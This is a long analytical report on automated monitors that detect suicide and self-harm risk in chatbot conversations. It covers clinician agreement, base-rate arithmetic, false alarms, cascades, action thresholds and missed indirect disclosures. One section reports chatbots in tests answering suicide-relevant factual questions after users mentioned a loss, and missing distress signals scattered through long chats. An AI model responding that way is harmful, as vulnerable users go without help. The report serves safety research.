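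The average kappa between a model and an expert was 0.65 for gpt-4o-mini, 0.63 for gpt-5-nano and 0.58 for Llama 4 Scout. All three agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. A model can do this without being a better judge than the experts, because if its answers fall near the middle of a group, it will match each member more often than members with opposite views match each other.

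The team had gpt-4o-mini label the main test set three times. They dropped two texts that received three different labels, which left 2,044. The model found no crisis in 60% of these, suicidal ideation in 19%, an anxiety crisis in 9%, self-harm in 7%, substance abuse or withdrawal in 4%, and violent thoughts and risk-taking in about 1% each. The three runs agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.94), but the model could have made the same mistakes each time. The experts did not label the main test set, so the evidence that the model labeled it correctly comes from the 206 texts.

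The paper describes this mix of labels as similar to real-world prevalence, but the 12 datasets were about mental health. The mix cannot be similar to prevalence in a general chatbot, where OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

The experts most often confused an anxiety crisis with no crisis. When one expert labelled a text an anxiety crisis, another labelled it no crisis about half the time. For risk-taking the figure was 36%, and they rarely confused the other categories. A developer who wants a monitor to flag severe anxiety as well as suicidal thoughts should therefore expect less consistent labels.

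### What agreement figures mean when crises are rare

Three psychologists labelled the 1,134 user turns in MindGuard's test set. Farinhas and colleagues report that all three agreed on 94.4% of the turns, but that Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.57. Alpha is similar to kappa but allows for more than two raters. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is how often pairs of raters disagree and Dₑ is how often they would disagree by chance.

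The psychologists were split on the other 5.6% of turns. In a two-to-one split, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so pairs disagreed on about 3.7% of all turns. Because nearly every turn was safe, raters who assigned unsafe labels at random at the same low rate would have disagreed on only about 8.7% of turns. Alpha is therefore 1 − 3.7/8.7, or 0.57. If half the turns had been unsafe, chance disagreement would have been about 50%, and the same 3.7% would have produced an alpha of 0.93. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes the same effect for kappa as the "prevalence paradox".

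The low alpha still points to a real problem. The psychologists disagreed on about 64 turns, more than the 42 that were finally labelled unsafe. Farinhas and colleagues used the majority's label. If they had counted a turn as unsafe whenever any psychologist marked it so, at least 64 turns would have been unsafe, and a monitor that matched the majority labels perfectly would have had a sensitivity of at most 66%.

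Areias and colleagues used the any-rater rule when they tested MindGuard's successor. For the same turns, they report an alpha of 0.60 and a Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one label dominates, of 0.88. For whole conversations, three quarters of which contained risk, the two statistics were nearly equal at 0.79 and 0.80. The psychologists often agreed that a conversation was risky but disagreed about when the risk began. When they chose different turns, the gap averaged about two turns.

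### Why some clinicians agree more than others

Krishnan and colleagues report some of the highest agreement. Three psychiatrists rated 20 Reddit posts on the four-level scale, and weighted kappa for each pair was between 0.94 and 0.96. Each pair disagreed on two or three posts, always by one level, which this kappa penalises only a ninth as much as a three-level disagreement. All three psychiatrists also worked in the same hospital department. Twenty posts are too few to show much about agreement on the difficult boundary between passive thoughts and active planning. One psychiatrist alone labelled the other 496 posts.

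Clinicians seem to agree more on what kind of crisis a text shows than on how severe it is. Lyu and colleagues had two trainee clinical psychologists relabel 94 messages from the *Between Help and Harm* data. The trainees chose the same category for 81 messages (κ = 0.79) but the same severity for only 59 (κ = 0.51). They settled 52 messages by a deference rule agreed in advance. Recalculating the results with the second trainee's labels changed one of the model's miss rates by 9.8 percentage points, although the model's answers were the same.

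K-Bench shows a similar pattern in longer conversations. Six clinicians rated 151 transcripts, with at least three ratings for each. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 82% of the questions about identifying suicide risk, but chose the same level of suicide severity only 66% of the time. They agreed on self-harm severity 84% of the time. So the labels are less reliable for a monitor meant to flag only the most urgent suicide risk than for one meant to flag any suicide risk.

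Judging a chatbot's reply gives clinicians more to disagree about, because they can agree that a user is at risk and still prefer different responses. When clinicians reviewed ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI in 2025, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If they had called half the replies desirable, chance would have produced 50% agreement, and the observed range would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.42 to 0.54. The replies came from challenging conversations, so agreement on ordinary ones may be higher.

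*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports much worse agreement. Three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot replies on eight factors, and their intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect consistency, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Adding more psychiatrists would make the average steadier but would not settle how strict a reviewer should be.

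Real conversations are also less clear than invented ones. Five clinical experts independently labelled 200 segments from a mental health chatbot already in use. The researchers then gave a single model five prompts, each telling it to flag more readily than the last. Its false-negative rate fell from 87% to 0% as false alarms rose, and most of its errors were on segments the experts had disagreed about. Many of those errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous text. Consensus labels don't show this ambiguity, because a three-to-two vote produces the same label as a unanimous one.

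### Do clinicians and an automated judge agree?

Clinicians cannot read enough conversations to test every new model, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such a judge agrees with clinicians, as part of validating VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), an automated test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Language models played ten users with different levels of risk and openness, and talked to three general-purpose chatbots in 90 conversations of up to 20 turns. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, including whether it detected risk, asked about it and guided the user to human care.

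Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians, 0.81 between their consensus and the main judge, GPT-4o, and 0.77 to 0.82 between the consensus and three other judge models. By this measure, the judges agree with the consensus about as well as clinicians agree with one another. The comparison favours the judges somewhat, since a consensus removes some of the individual clinicians' errors. The judges also missed 15% to 23% of the consensus ratings in the most harmful category, depending on the model.

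The six clinicians disagreed about a quarter of the time, and the most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst. All six worked for Spring Health, which developed VERA-MH, and they trained together and received feedback during the study. Clinicians without that preparation would probably agree less.

Clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at a median of 3 out of 5. The clinicians' ratings of how openly a user disclosed risk matched the researchers' instructions only 37% of the time, so the test may not cover indirect disclosure as well as its designers intended. The judge agreed with clinicians more closely when the user was at imminent risk or spoke openly.

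VERA-MH's results suggest how chatbots fail, though it doesn't test a separate monitor. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports that clinicians faulted a chatbot for failing to notice risk in only 4 of 270 ratings. In 144 of the 270, they faulted it for not finding out whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe, which a helpline banner would not ask.

### Why detecting disclosure is different from predicting suicide

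Even if all clinicians agreed on what a text shows, they could not know what its writer will do. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Franklin and colleagues in which the traditional approach of relying on known risk factors predicted suicidal behaviour only slightly better than chance.

Machine learning has improved on this, though not enough to identify individuals reliably. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* reviews 53 studies, covering research up to April 2025. The algorithms identified 45% to 82% of people who later died by suicide or needed hospital treatment for self-harm, with a specificity of 91% to 95%. Their positive predictive value was only 6% to 17%, and it would fall to an estimated 0.1% in populations where these outcomes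 are rare.

The base rate explains the drop. In 2022 the US suicide rate was 14.2 per 100,000 people. Suppose a flag from a good algorithm multiplies a person's odds of dying by suicide that year by ten, about the best result in the review. The risk among flagged people would then be about 142 per 100,000, or one in 700. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* reports a pooled AUC of 0.84 for suicide attempts, meaning that 84% of the time a model scores a random adolescent who attempts suicide higher than a random one who does not. The models rank adolescents fairly well, but the base rate problem remains.

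Even a monitor that detected suicidal thoughts perfectly would predict suicide poorly. Elbarbary and colleagues report that 5.2% of US adults had serious thoughts of suicide. Even if everyone who died by suicide came from that group, only about one in 370 of its members would die in a given year. Many people who die by suicide also give no warning that a monitor could detect. According to MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026), most deny suicidal intent when asked.

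Researchers who want to predict behaviour look beyond what a person says about suicide. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* describes an intake system meant to identify who may be in an active suicidal crisis within hours. Because patients may not answer a direct question truthfully, the system also looks for risk factors in their medical history, such as painful illness and sleep problems. A monitor on a general chatbot usually has access only to the conversation.

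Disclosed risk is therefore a more realistic target for a crisis monitor than future suicide. California's law on companion chatbots likewise requires evidence-based ways to measure suicidal ideation. A person who says they want to die needs help whether or not they would have gone on to attempt suicide. If a flag leads to help and the person survives, the flag would count as a false alarm in a study of prediction.

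## Missed crises and false alarms when crises are rare

People disclose suicide risk far more often than they die by suicide, but these disclosures are still rare among the messages sent to a general chatbot. A monitor can therefore classify more than 99% of messages correctly and still raise mostly false alarms.

The share of flags that are real depends on the monitor's sensitivity (s), its specificity (c) and the base rate (p). For a message picked at random, the chance that it is a crisis and the monitor flags it is s·p. The chance that it is harmless and the monitor flags it anyway is (1 − c)(1 − p). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the true flags divided by all flags:

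PPV = s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p))

Nelson and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992 for Verily's filter. At a base rate of 2%, s·p is 0.0198 and (1 − c)(1 − p) is 0.0078, so about 72% of flags are real. At 0.05%, which is OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT messages that show suicidal thoughts or intent, only about 6% are. For a million messages, the formula gives:

| Base rate | Crises | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
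|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 495,000 | 4,000 | 99% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 19,800 | 7,840 | 72% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 4,950 | 7,960 | 38% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 495 | 7,996 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 7,999 | 1% |

When fewer than 2% of messages are crises, the number of false flags hardly changes as crises become rarer, because nearly all the messages are already harmless. Better sensitivity would not help much, since at 0.05% catching every crisis would raise the number of true flags only from 495 to 500. For half of its flags to be real at that rate, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 2,000, a specificity of 99.95%.

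A specificity of 0.992 may also be too high, because the harmless messages in Verily's test were routine health questions about things like appointments and billing. On another set of messages, all related to mental health, the filter's specificity was 0.859, and Nelson and colleagues projected that 12% of its flags would be real at a base rate of 2%. At a base rate of 0.05%, about 0.3% would be real, or roughly one in 290. Most messages to a general chatbot have nothing to do with mental health, so 0.859 is probably too low for that setting.

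Developers should not choose a monitor on positive predictive value alone. At a base rate of 2%, OpenAI's general content filter had a projected positive predictive value of 90% on Verily's test messages, compared with Verily's 72%, but the filter missed 58% of the crises.

### How rare crises are on ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. According to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025), that was 1.2 million people in the first group and slightly fewer than 600,000 in the second. The groups overlap, so they can't be added together. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% contained signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT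 had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the percentages had not changed, the two groups would have grown to about 1.35 million and 630,000 people. In May 2026, OpenAI still described such cases as uncommon but gave no new percentages, so the October 2025 estimates appear to be the latest.

OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially, and that small differences in how it measures rare events can have a large effect on the results. For example, suppose the true base rate is 0.05%, and a company estimates it by running a monitor like Verily's over a million messages. The monitor would flag about 8,490 messages, or 0.85%. The company could subtract the false flags it expected, but if it believed the specificity was 0.9925 when it was really 0.992, it would subtract too few and conclude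 that crises were twice as common as they are. If it believed the specificity was 0.9915, it would conclude that there were no crises at all. Having people check a sample of the flags would avoid this problem, but it would not reveal the crises that the monitor missed.

OpenAI also described the trade-off between precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives," the company wrote. It compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a monitor as accurate as Verily's filter would raise about 80 false flags for every true one.

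### How false alarms add up for one user

A false-positive rate of 0.8% applies to each message, so the chance of a false flag grows with the number of messages a person sends. If errors are independent, the chance that 200 harmless messages all pass without a false flag is 0.992²⁰⁰, or about 20%, which leaves about an 80% chance of at least one false flag.

This makes it hard to use message flags to find users in crisis, even though the base rate is higher among users than among messages. Suppose 100,000 users each send 20 messages in a week. The monitor would wrongly flag about 15% of those not in crisis at least once, or about 14,800 people. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, it could find at most 150 users who had shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Only about 1% of the flagged users would be in that group, compared with 6% of flagged messages.

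In practice the errors are probably not independent, because a monitor that misreads a user's dark humour once will probably misread it again. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors at Microsoft that look for risky behaviour in a chatbot's replies, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging attachment. In 705 conversations, after a detector flagged one of these behaviours in a reply, it was about 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to flag the same behaviour in the next reply. Many of those flags may have been correct, so the result does not show how false alarms cluster.

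Clustering concentrates false alarms on fewer users without changing the average number. A user who sends 200 harmless messages would get 1.6 false flags on average either way. If the flags came in runs of four, the chance of getting any would fall from 80% to about 33%, but the affected users would see the banner repeatedly. They might then ignore it if they were later in real danger.

### What a second check adds

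A cascade, in which a second check reviews every flag, can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose the second check has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 on the flags from the million messages at a base rate of 0.05%. It would confirm 470 of the 495 true flags and about 400 of the 7,996 false ones, raising the share of flags that are real from 6% to 54%. Overall sensitivity would fall from 99% to 94% (0.990 × 0.95), so the system would miss 30 crises instead of 5.

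The calculation assumes that the two checks make their errors independently. But a message like "this job is killing me" could easily fool both, and the harmless messages that reach the second check are the ones the first mistook for crises. In tests by Areias and colleagues, the second check kept about 99% of the true flags, but it also let through about 16% of the false flags on single messages and 79% on Reddit posts, rather than the assumed 5%. In the example, the share of flags that are real would be about 28% with the single-message rates and 7% with the Reddit rates, the latter barely higher than without the second check.

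Akpinar and colleagues compared a cascade with its parts. A small classifier scored each chatbot reply for eight risky behaviours, and a language model reviewed the replies that the classifier flagged. The system reported a behaviour only if both models detected it. To avoid losing too many true cases at the first stage, the researchers set the classifier's threshold so that it caught at least 90% of them on a separate set of replies.

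| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.763 | 0.742 |
| Language model alone | 0.801 | 0.779 |
| Cascade | 0.860 | 0.761 |

The cascade had the best precision, and its recall was slightly below the language model's. It had better recall than the classifier alone because the classifier used a stricter threshold when run by itself. Performance was weaker in some areas than the averages show, and all the detectors did poorly on claims of emotion. The test covered chatbots' behaviour rather than users' crises.

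The cascade saved more computation when the behaviours were rare. On the test set, which contained many examples of the behaviours, it needed 73% fewer language-model checks than using the language model alone. On a random sample of ordinary conversations, it needed 97% fewer. A crisis monitor would probably save a similar amount. In the worked example, the second check runs on only about 8,500 of the million messages.

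### Matching the threshold to the action

An operator can calculate how likely a crisis must be before a monitor's flag should trigger a particular action. Let B be the good done by acting in a real crisis, C the harm done by acting when there is none, and q the probability that the flagged message is a crisis. Acting is worthwhile when q·B is greater than (1 − q)·C, or equivalently when q is greater than C/(B + C).

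Suppose a helpline banner does 200 times as much good in a crisis as harm in a false alarm. The operator should then show it whenever the probability of a crisis is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. A call to a relative can do more harm, because it can reveal something the user wanted to keep private and damage the relationship. If the call does only twice as much good in a crisis as harm in a false alarm, the operator should make it only when the probability is above one in three. These weights are invented, and people will disagree about them, but almost any reasonable choice gives a much lower threshold for the banner than for the call.

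The rule applies to messages that only just reach the threshold, not to the average flag. If 54% of all flags are real, calling a relative looks justified on average. But some flags come from explicit statements of intent and others from ambiguous remarks that barely reached the threshold. Perhaps only 5% of the ambiguous remarks reflect real crises, in which case the operator should not call anyone about them.

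Even if a monitor's score matched the probability of a crisis in testing, it usually won't in real use. Suppose developers calibrated a monitor on a test set in which half the messages were crises, so that 60% of messages with a score of 0.60 really were crises, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In ordinary use at a base rate of 0.05%, harmless messages outnumber crises by 1,999 to 1, so the odds at that score fall to 1.5 in 1,999 and the probability to less than 0.1%. A message would need a score of about 0.999 to have a one-in-three chance of being a crisis. These figures assume that crises and harmless messages in real use each look like those in the test set. Akpinar and colleagues also caution against assuming that calibration carries over to real traffic.

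According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, when its systems detect that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents, unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI accepts that some of these alerts will be false alarms but argues that this is better than staying silent. ChatGPT may also encourage someone to contact a helpline or a person they trust, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*. This is less intrusive than contacting parents, so it needs much less certainty.

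A strict threshold for alerting parents can also mean that no alert arrives when one should. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts arrived. The cause is disputed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), reported OpenAI's reply that alerts can take hours to activate and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media, the nonprofit behind the institute, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough.

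### Alert fatigue

People who respond to alarms that are nearly always false tend to start dismissing them quickly, including the real ones, a problem called alert fatigue. Nelson and colleagues recommend that people review a monitor's flags to prevent alert fatigue in the staff who respond to them, but the reviewers face the same problem. If 6% of flags are real, a reviewer who reads 240 a day will see about 14 real crises and 226 false alarms.

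Tired reviewers can miss more crises than the monitor does. In the example of a million messages, the monitor misses 5 of the 500 crises. If reviewers wrongly dismissed 10% of the true flags, they would miss about 50 more. The sensitivity of the whole system would then be 89%, but a developer who reported only the monitor's sensitivity would report 99%.

The workload can also be too large to manage. A service with ten million messages a day would produce about 85,000 flags. At two minutes each, reading them would take roughly 350 people working eight-hour days. The second check from the earlier example would reduce this to about 8,700 flags and 36 people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review, and Ash's auditors tightened their threshold when their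 clinicians could not keep up with the flags.

### What a test with few crises can show

Developers need many real crises to show that a monitor rarely misses one. If a monitor with a true miss rate of m is tested on n crises, the chance that it catches them all is (1 − m)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when m is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A monitor that catches every crisis in the test could therefore plausibly have a miss rate as high as 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

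To show that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of crises, a developer would need to test it on 300 crisis messages and have it catch all of them. If 0.05% of messages involve a crisis, clinicians would have to label about 600,000 randomly chosen messages to find 300.

The rule of three can mislead when it is applied to all conversations instead of only to crises. When clinicians read 600 random Ash conversations, they found no end-to-end misses, and Stamatis and colleagues used the rule to put an upper limit of 3/600, or 0.5%, on the rate. Most of those conversations had nothing to do with suicide or self-harm. Only 6 of the 600, or 1%, were real cases, so end-to-end misses in 0.5% of conversations would mean that half of all crises went without help. The rule is rough for such small numbers, but an exact calculation still gives an upper limit of 39% of crises. Stamatis and colleagues caution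 against treating their limit as an estimate of sensitivity.

A test set with many crises gives a narrower interval for the miss rate, but it usually has that many only because somebody wrote or selected them. Verily's filter missed 9 of 900 simulated crises, which puts its miss rate between 0.5% and 1.9%. That interval accounts only for chance in which messages ended up in the test, so the miss rate in real use could fall outside it if real users write differently from the simulated ones.

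The rule of three also applies to false alarms. At a base rate of 0.05%, about half of a monitor's flags would be real if its specificity were 99.95%. To establish that specificity, the monitor would need to raise no false flags on 6,000 harmless messages. Verily's test had 900. A filter that raised no false flags on those 900 could still have a false-positive rate of 0.33%, and then only about 13% of its flags would be real.

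## Missed crises when people speak indirectly

Verily's filter missed only 1% of simulated crises, but most of the simulated messages stated the danger outright, and people in real danger often hint at it. Dana never mentioned suicide when she asked for a shorter email because she "won't be around much longer anyway". Her message is an indirect disclosure, which conveys risk through a hint, metaphor, coded word, question or context. Few studies report the miss rate for indirect disclosures separately, but the available results suggest that monitors miss them considerably more often than plain statements.

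*Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) cites a meta-analysis estimating that only 46.3% of people with suicidal thoughts disclose them. If people tell chatbots about as often as they tell other people, a monitor that caught 90% of disclosures would identify about 42% of users with suicidal thoughts.

### What the monitor would need to know

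Indirect disclosures differ in what a monitor has to know to recognise them. Most of the invented examples below could also be harmless:

| Kind | Example | What the monitor needs to know | Is one message enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | "I'm ready to put this weight down for good" | Whether the user means dying or, say, leaving a job | Sometimes |
| Euphemism or slang | An online community's substitute word for suicide | What the word means in that community | Usually, if the monitor knows the word |
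| Factual question after bad news | A user who has just lost his job asks something that could bear on suicide | The bad news, and why the answer might matter | Only if both are in the same message |
| Farewell or giving things away | "Who should get my guitar?" | Whether there is an ordinary reason, such as a move abroad | Rarely |
| Private code | A harmless word to which the user gave a hidden meaning earlier | The message that explained the code | No |
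| Denial after disclosure | "Forget what I said, I'm fine" | What the user said before | No |
| Fiction | A story whose narrator plans to die | Whether the narrator stands for the user | Sometimes, but the full history may not be enough either |

A monitor can often recognise a metaphor without being able to tell what it stands for. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes a detector in which a language model answers fixed questions about a post, including whether its language is metaphorical or exaggerated. This helps the detector avoid mistaking "this job is killing me" for a crisis. But people who want to die also use metaphors, so a monitor that treats metaphor as a sign of safety will miss some of them.

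Slang is easier to catch if the monitor recognizes the word. An operator can add a new term to a keyword list in minutes, but only after somebody notices it. Ten experts advised Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) on *VEILED-SH*, a set of 10,003 mostly Singaporean messages for testing how chatbots respond to indirect expressions of suicide, self-harm and distress. The experts pointed to local youth slang and abbreviations that keep changing.

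A factual question or a farewell may seem ordinary unless it is read with what the user said earlier. If a user mentions losing his job and asks a factual question three messages later, a monitor that scores each message in isolation could reasonably pass both. Earlier messages often contain the innocent explanation too, such as that a user who is giving away his guitar is moving abroad.

A monitor can't recognise a private code without the message that set it up. The Ash user whose coded messages went unflagged had explained the code beforehand. If a user explains a code in an earlier conversation, even a monitor that reads the whole current conversation will miss it. Denials also cause misses, because the newest message makes the risk look lower. "I'm fine" may be true, or the user may want to avoid a banner or a call to their parents. An operator can reduce misses from denials by keeping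 a flag active for several turns after the user takes a statement back.

A monitor may be unable to tell whether fiction reflects a real crisis, however much it reads, because a novelist and a suicidal person could write the same story and ask for the same revisions. A monitor that flags all such fiction, as Anthropic's does, doesn't have to tell the two writers apart.

Other people's posts can also supply context. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation* looked for suicidal thoughts that social media users had not stated. Adding users' interactions with peers to their posting history improved detection by an average of 10% over models that used only the history. A chatbot monitor has no record of a user's interactions with other people.

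Trained people disagree about indirect messages too. Tan and colleagues had three peer-support workers and three clinicians label the same 30 messages for the writer's intent, the purpose of the message and the right kind of response. They measured each pair's agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of labels both people chose divided by the number either chose. It averaged 0.51 among the peer-support workers and 0.55 among the clinicians. Some of this disagreement was about how to respond, so agreement on risk alone may be higher. Even so, many hints may have no single correct label.

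### The Verily study

Nelson and colleagues used language models to write the 1,800 messages in their main test. The 900 crisis messages included 100 each for abuse, neglect, eating disorders, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse and violence towards others, plus 100 that mixed several of these. More than half of the 1,800 messages contained spelling, grammar or punctuation errors, to resemble real texting. Two clinicians labelled every message as a crisis or not and agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.99).

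The team also used 794 human-written messages from the suicide and self-harm part of a public NVIDIA dataset. Half involved crises. Two clinicians checked the existing labels and changed about 7%.

| Filter | Sensitivity, simulated messages | Crises missed, of 900 | Sensitivity, human-written messages | Crises missed, of 397 | Specificity, human-written messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 0.990 | 9 | 0.982 | 7 | 0.859 |
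| OpenAI general moderation | 0.419 | 523 | 0.882 | 47 | 0.899 |
| NVIDIA general guardrail | 0.759 | 217 | 0.907 | 37 | 0.886 |

The main reason OpenAI's filter did far better on the human-written messages seems to be that they were all about suicide and self-harm. The simulated messages included topics the filter was not designed to cover. The filter caught only 10% of the simulated messages about neglect and 21% of those about psychosis, compared with 68% for suicide and 92% for violence towards others. NVIDIA's result on the human-written messages is probably too favourable, because NVIDIA had used some of them to train its filter.

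These results provide little evidence about how often Verily's filter misses hints. Nelson and colleagues classed 91.1% of the crisis messages as direct and 8.9% as ambiguous, or about 820 and 80 messages, but did not report sensitivity separately for the two groups. If all 9 of the messages that the filter missed were ambiguous, it missed 11% of the ambiguous ones. If they were all direct, it missed none of the ambiguous ones and 1.1% of the direct ones. Because the sample included only about 80 ambiguous messages, the true miss rate for such messages could be as high as about 20%.

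The same arithmetic shows that the general filters also missed many plain statements. Even if OpenAI's filter missed all 80 ambiguous messages, it must have missed at least 443 (54%) of the direct ones, and NVIDIA's at least 137 (17%). Many of those messages were about topics the filters did not cover, so a company could reduce these misses by choosing a filter with the right categories, though that would not necessarily help with hints.

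The 80 ambiguous messages were probably also easier to recognize than many real hints, since two clinicians who saw them without any context still agreed on nearly all of them. In one example, a user writes of always "walking on eggshells" around a man who frightens her. If the ambiguous messages were spread evenly across the nine groups, only about nine concerned suicide. Another 8.6% of the crisis messages, partly overlapping with the ambiguous ones, used slang or masked language, but the study gives no separate result for these either.

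### Tests with harder language

Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, released a small open-source classifier in 2026 with ROOST, a nonprofit that supports open safety tools. It checks a chatbot's replies, one at a time, for content that encourages or assists suicide. According to ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, the classifier scored an F1 of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples held out from training. On a smaller, handmade set of indirect and coded cases, its sensitivity was about 0.89.

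The miss rate rose from around 1% to around 11%. Indirect wording may not be the only reason. The 1,200 examples were synthetic, like the training data, while people wrote the harder set, and classifiers usually do worse on text from a new source. Mila's classifier also doesn't read users' messages, which may be harder to interpret than chatbots' messages because some users try to hide what they mean.

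JUN is a health chatbot for women on probation or similar supervision in the United States. It compares each user message with a library of 5,738 short examples, adds the closest matches to a prompt, and has GPT-4o-mini decide whether the message is a crisis. Ihle, Wicks and colleagues (2026), in *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations*, tested it on 178 messages, 104 of them crises. Sensitivity was 0.83, so it missed about 18 crises, and it raised only about 2 false alarms. The 95% interval for the miss rate is about 11% to 26%. Ihle and colleagues suggest that JUN catches overt threats but misses some ambiguous signs of distress, though they did not publish a breakdown that would confirm this. JUN raised so few false alarms that they could probably make it more sensitive without adding too many.

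Detection seems to drop much more with general guard models. In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues at Google (2026) generated self-harm queries from a detailed list of subtopics and from published accounts of real harms. One guard model rated 13.7% of human-written queries from an existing dataset as safe, but 56.4% of the new, more nuanced ones. The 56.4% is not a miss rate for crises, because some of the new queries were written as if by researchers or healthcare professionals, and "safe" may be the right label for those. But the guard models also flagged few of the chatbots' replies to these queries. The paper's automated judge, which was right about 91% of the time in a human check, rated 16% of the replies as harmful or risky, while the three guard models flagged between 0.6% and 4.2%.

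*InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) tested four chatbots in 17 scenarios about family caregivers, with a language model judging the replies. The scenarios contained explicit signs of crisis and masked ones, such as a caregiver saying she doesn't know how much longer she can keep going. The best chatbot detected 44.8% of crises and the worst 11.8%. These rates combine explicit and masked signs, so they don't show how much harder the masked ones were to detect. The test was small, and it evaluated chatbots' own replies rather than separate monitors.

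Larger datasets are hard to use as evidence because of how they are labeled. Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, sorted social media posts into nine categories, including suicidal ideation. GPT-4o-mini missed 32.5% of the 2,000 posts in that category, while a much simpler classifier trained on posts from the same dataset missed 2.0%. But the labels were based mostly on the forum where each post appeared. The trained classifier could have learned how people write on a suicide forum without learning to recognize indirect signs of suicidal thoughts, and GPT-4o-mini may have been correct when it labeled some of the posts as depression.

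In *MHDash* (2026), the best of eight models missed 26.3% of cases of suicidal ideation, and models missed moderate risk more often than extreme risk. A miss here may mean only that the model chose a neighbouring category, such as suicidal behaviour.

Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025), in *CRADLE Bench*, had clinicians label 600 Reddit posts, with separate categories for passive and active suicidal thoughts. GPT-5 recovered 87% of the labels, counting "no crisis" as a label. The clinicians were told to assign a crisis label only when there were clear indicators, so a vague hint counts as no crisis, and a model that overlooks it is scored as correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned nothing usable for 14 of the posts because a content filter blocked them. If this happened to a monitor in use, the operator would have to flag the blocked messages or risk missing crises among them.

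### Chatbots and the question after bad news

In the best-known test of this problem, from 2025, Moore and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, gave chatbots messages in which a user mentioned a loss and then asked for factual information that could be relevant to suicide. Some chatbots simply answered the question. Madad cites a failure rate of about 20% for chatbots' responses to crisis signals in the Stanford research, compared with 7% for human therapists. The models tested are now well out of date.

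Newer models do better when the hint is prominent. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, a simulated teenage girl opened the conversation by saying that everyone would be better off without her, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both asked about suicidal intent in their first reply. But GPT-5.5 did very badly when Peart and colleagues scattered signs of distress through a long conversation about everyday tasks, where they are much harder to notice than in an opening message.

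Tan and colleagues gave 2,001 of their indirect messages to five models from 2026, including GPT 5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and had three other language models judge the replies against reference answers. The reference answers came from language models that imitated the six practitioners, using 30 labelled examples for each. The five models gave emotional support 90% to almost 100% of the time when the reference answer called for it, but asked a clarifying question only 60% to 83% of the time when one was called for. GPT 5.6 Terra's replies fully met the reference answer between 37% and 91% of the time, depending on which practitioner was being imitated. The instructions told each model to act as a peer supporter or clinician, which probably made it more alert than a general assistant would be.

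Asking is often the only way to settle what a hint means. In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, models that read people's written answers missed much of the information about suicidality until the researchers added an explicit question about it. A monitor cannot ask questions itself, but its flag can prompt the primary model to ask. A caring question does little harm to a user who is not in crisis, so the monitor's threshold for flagging can be low.

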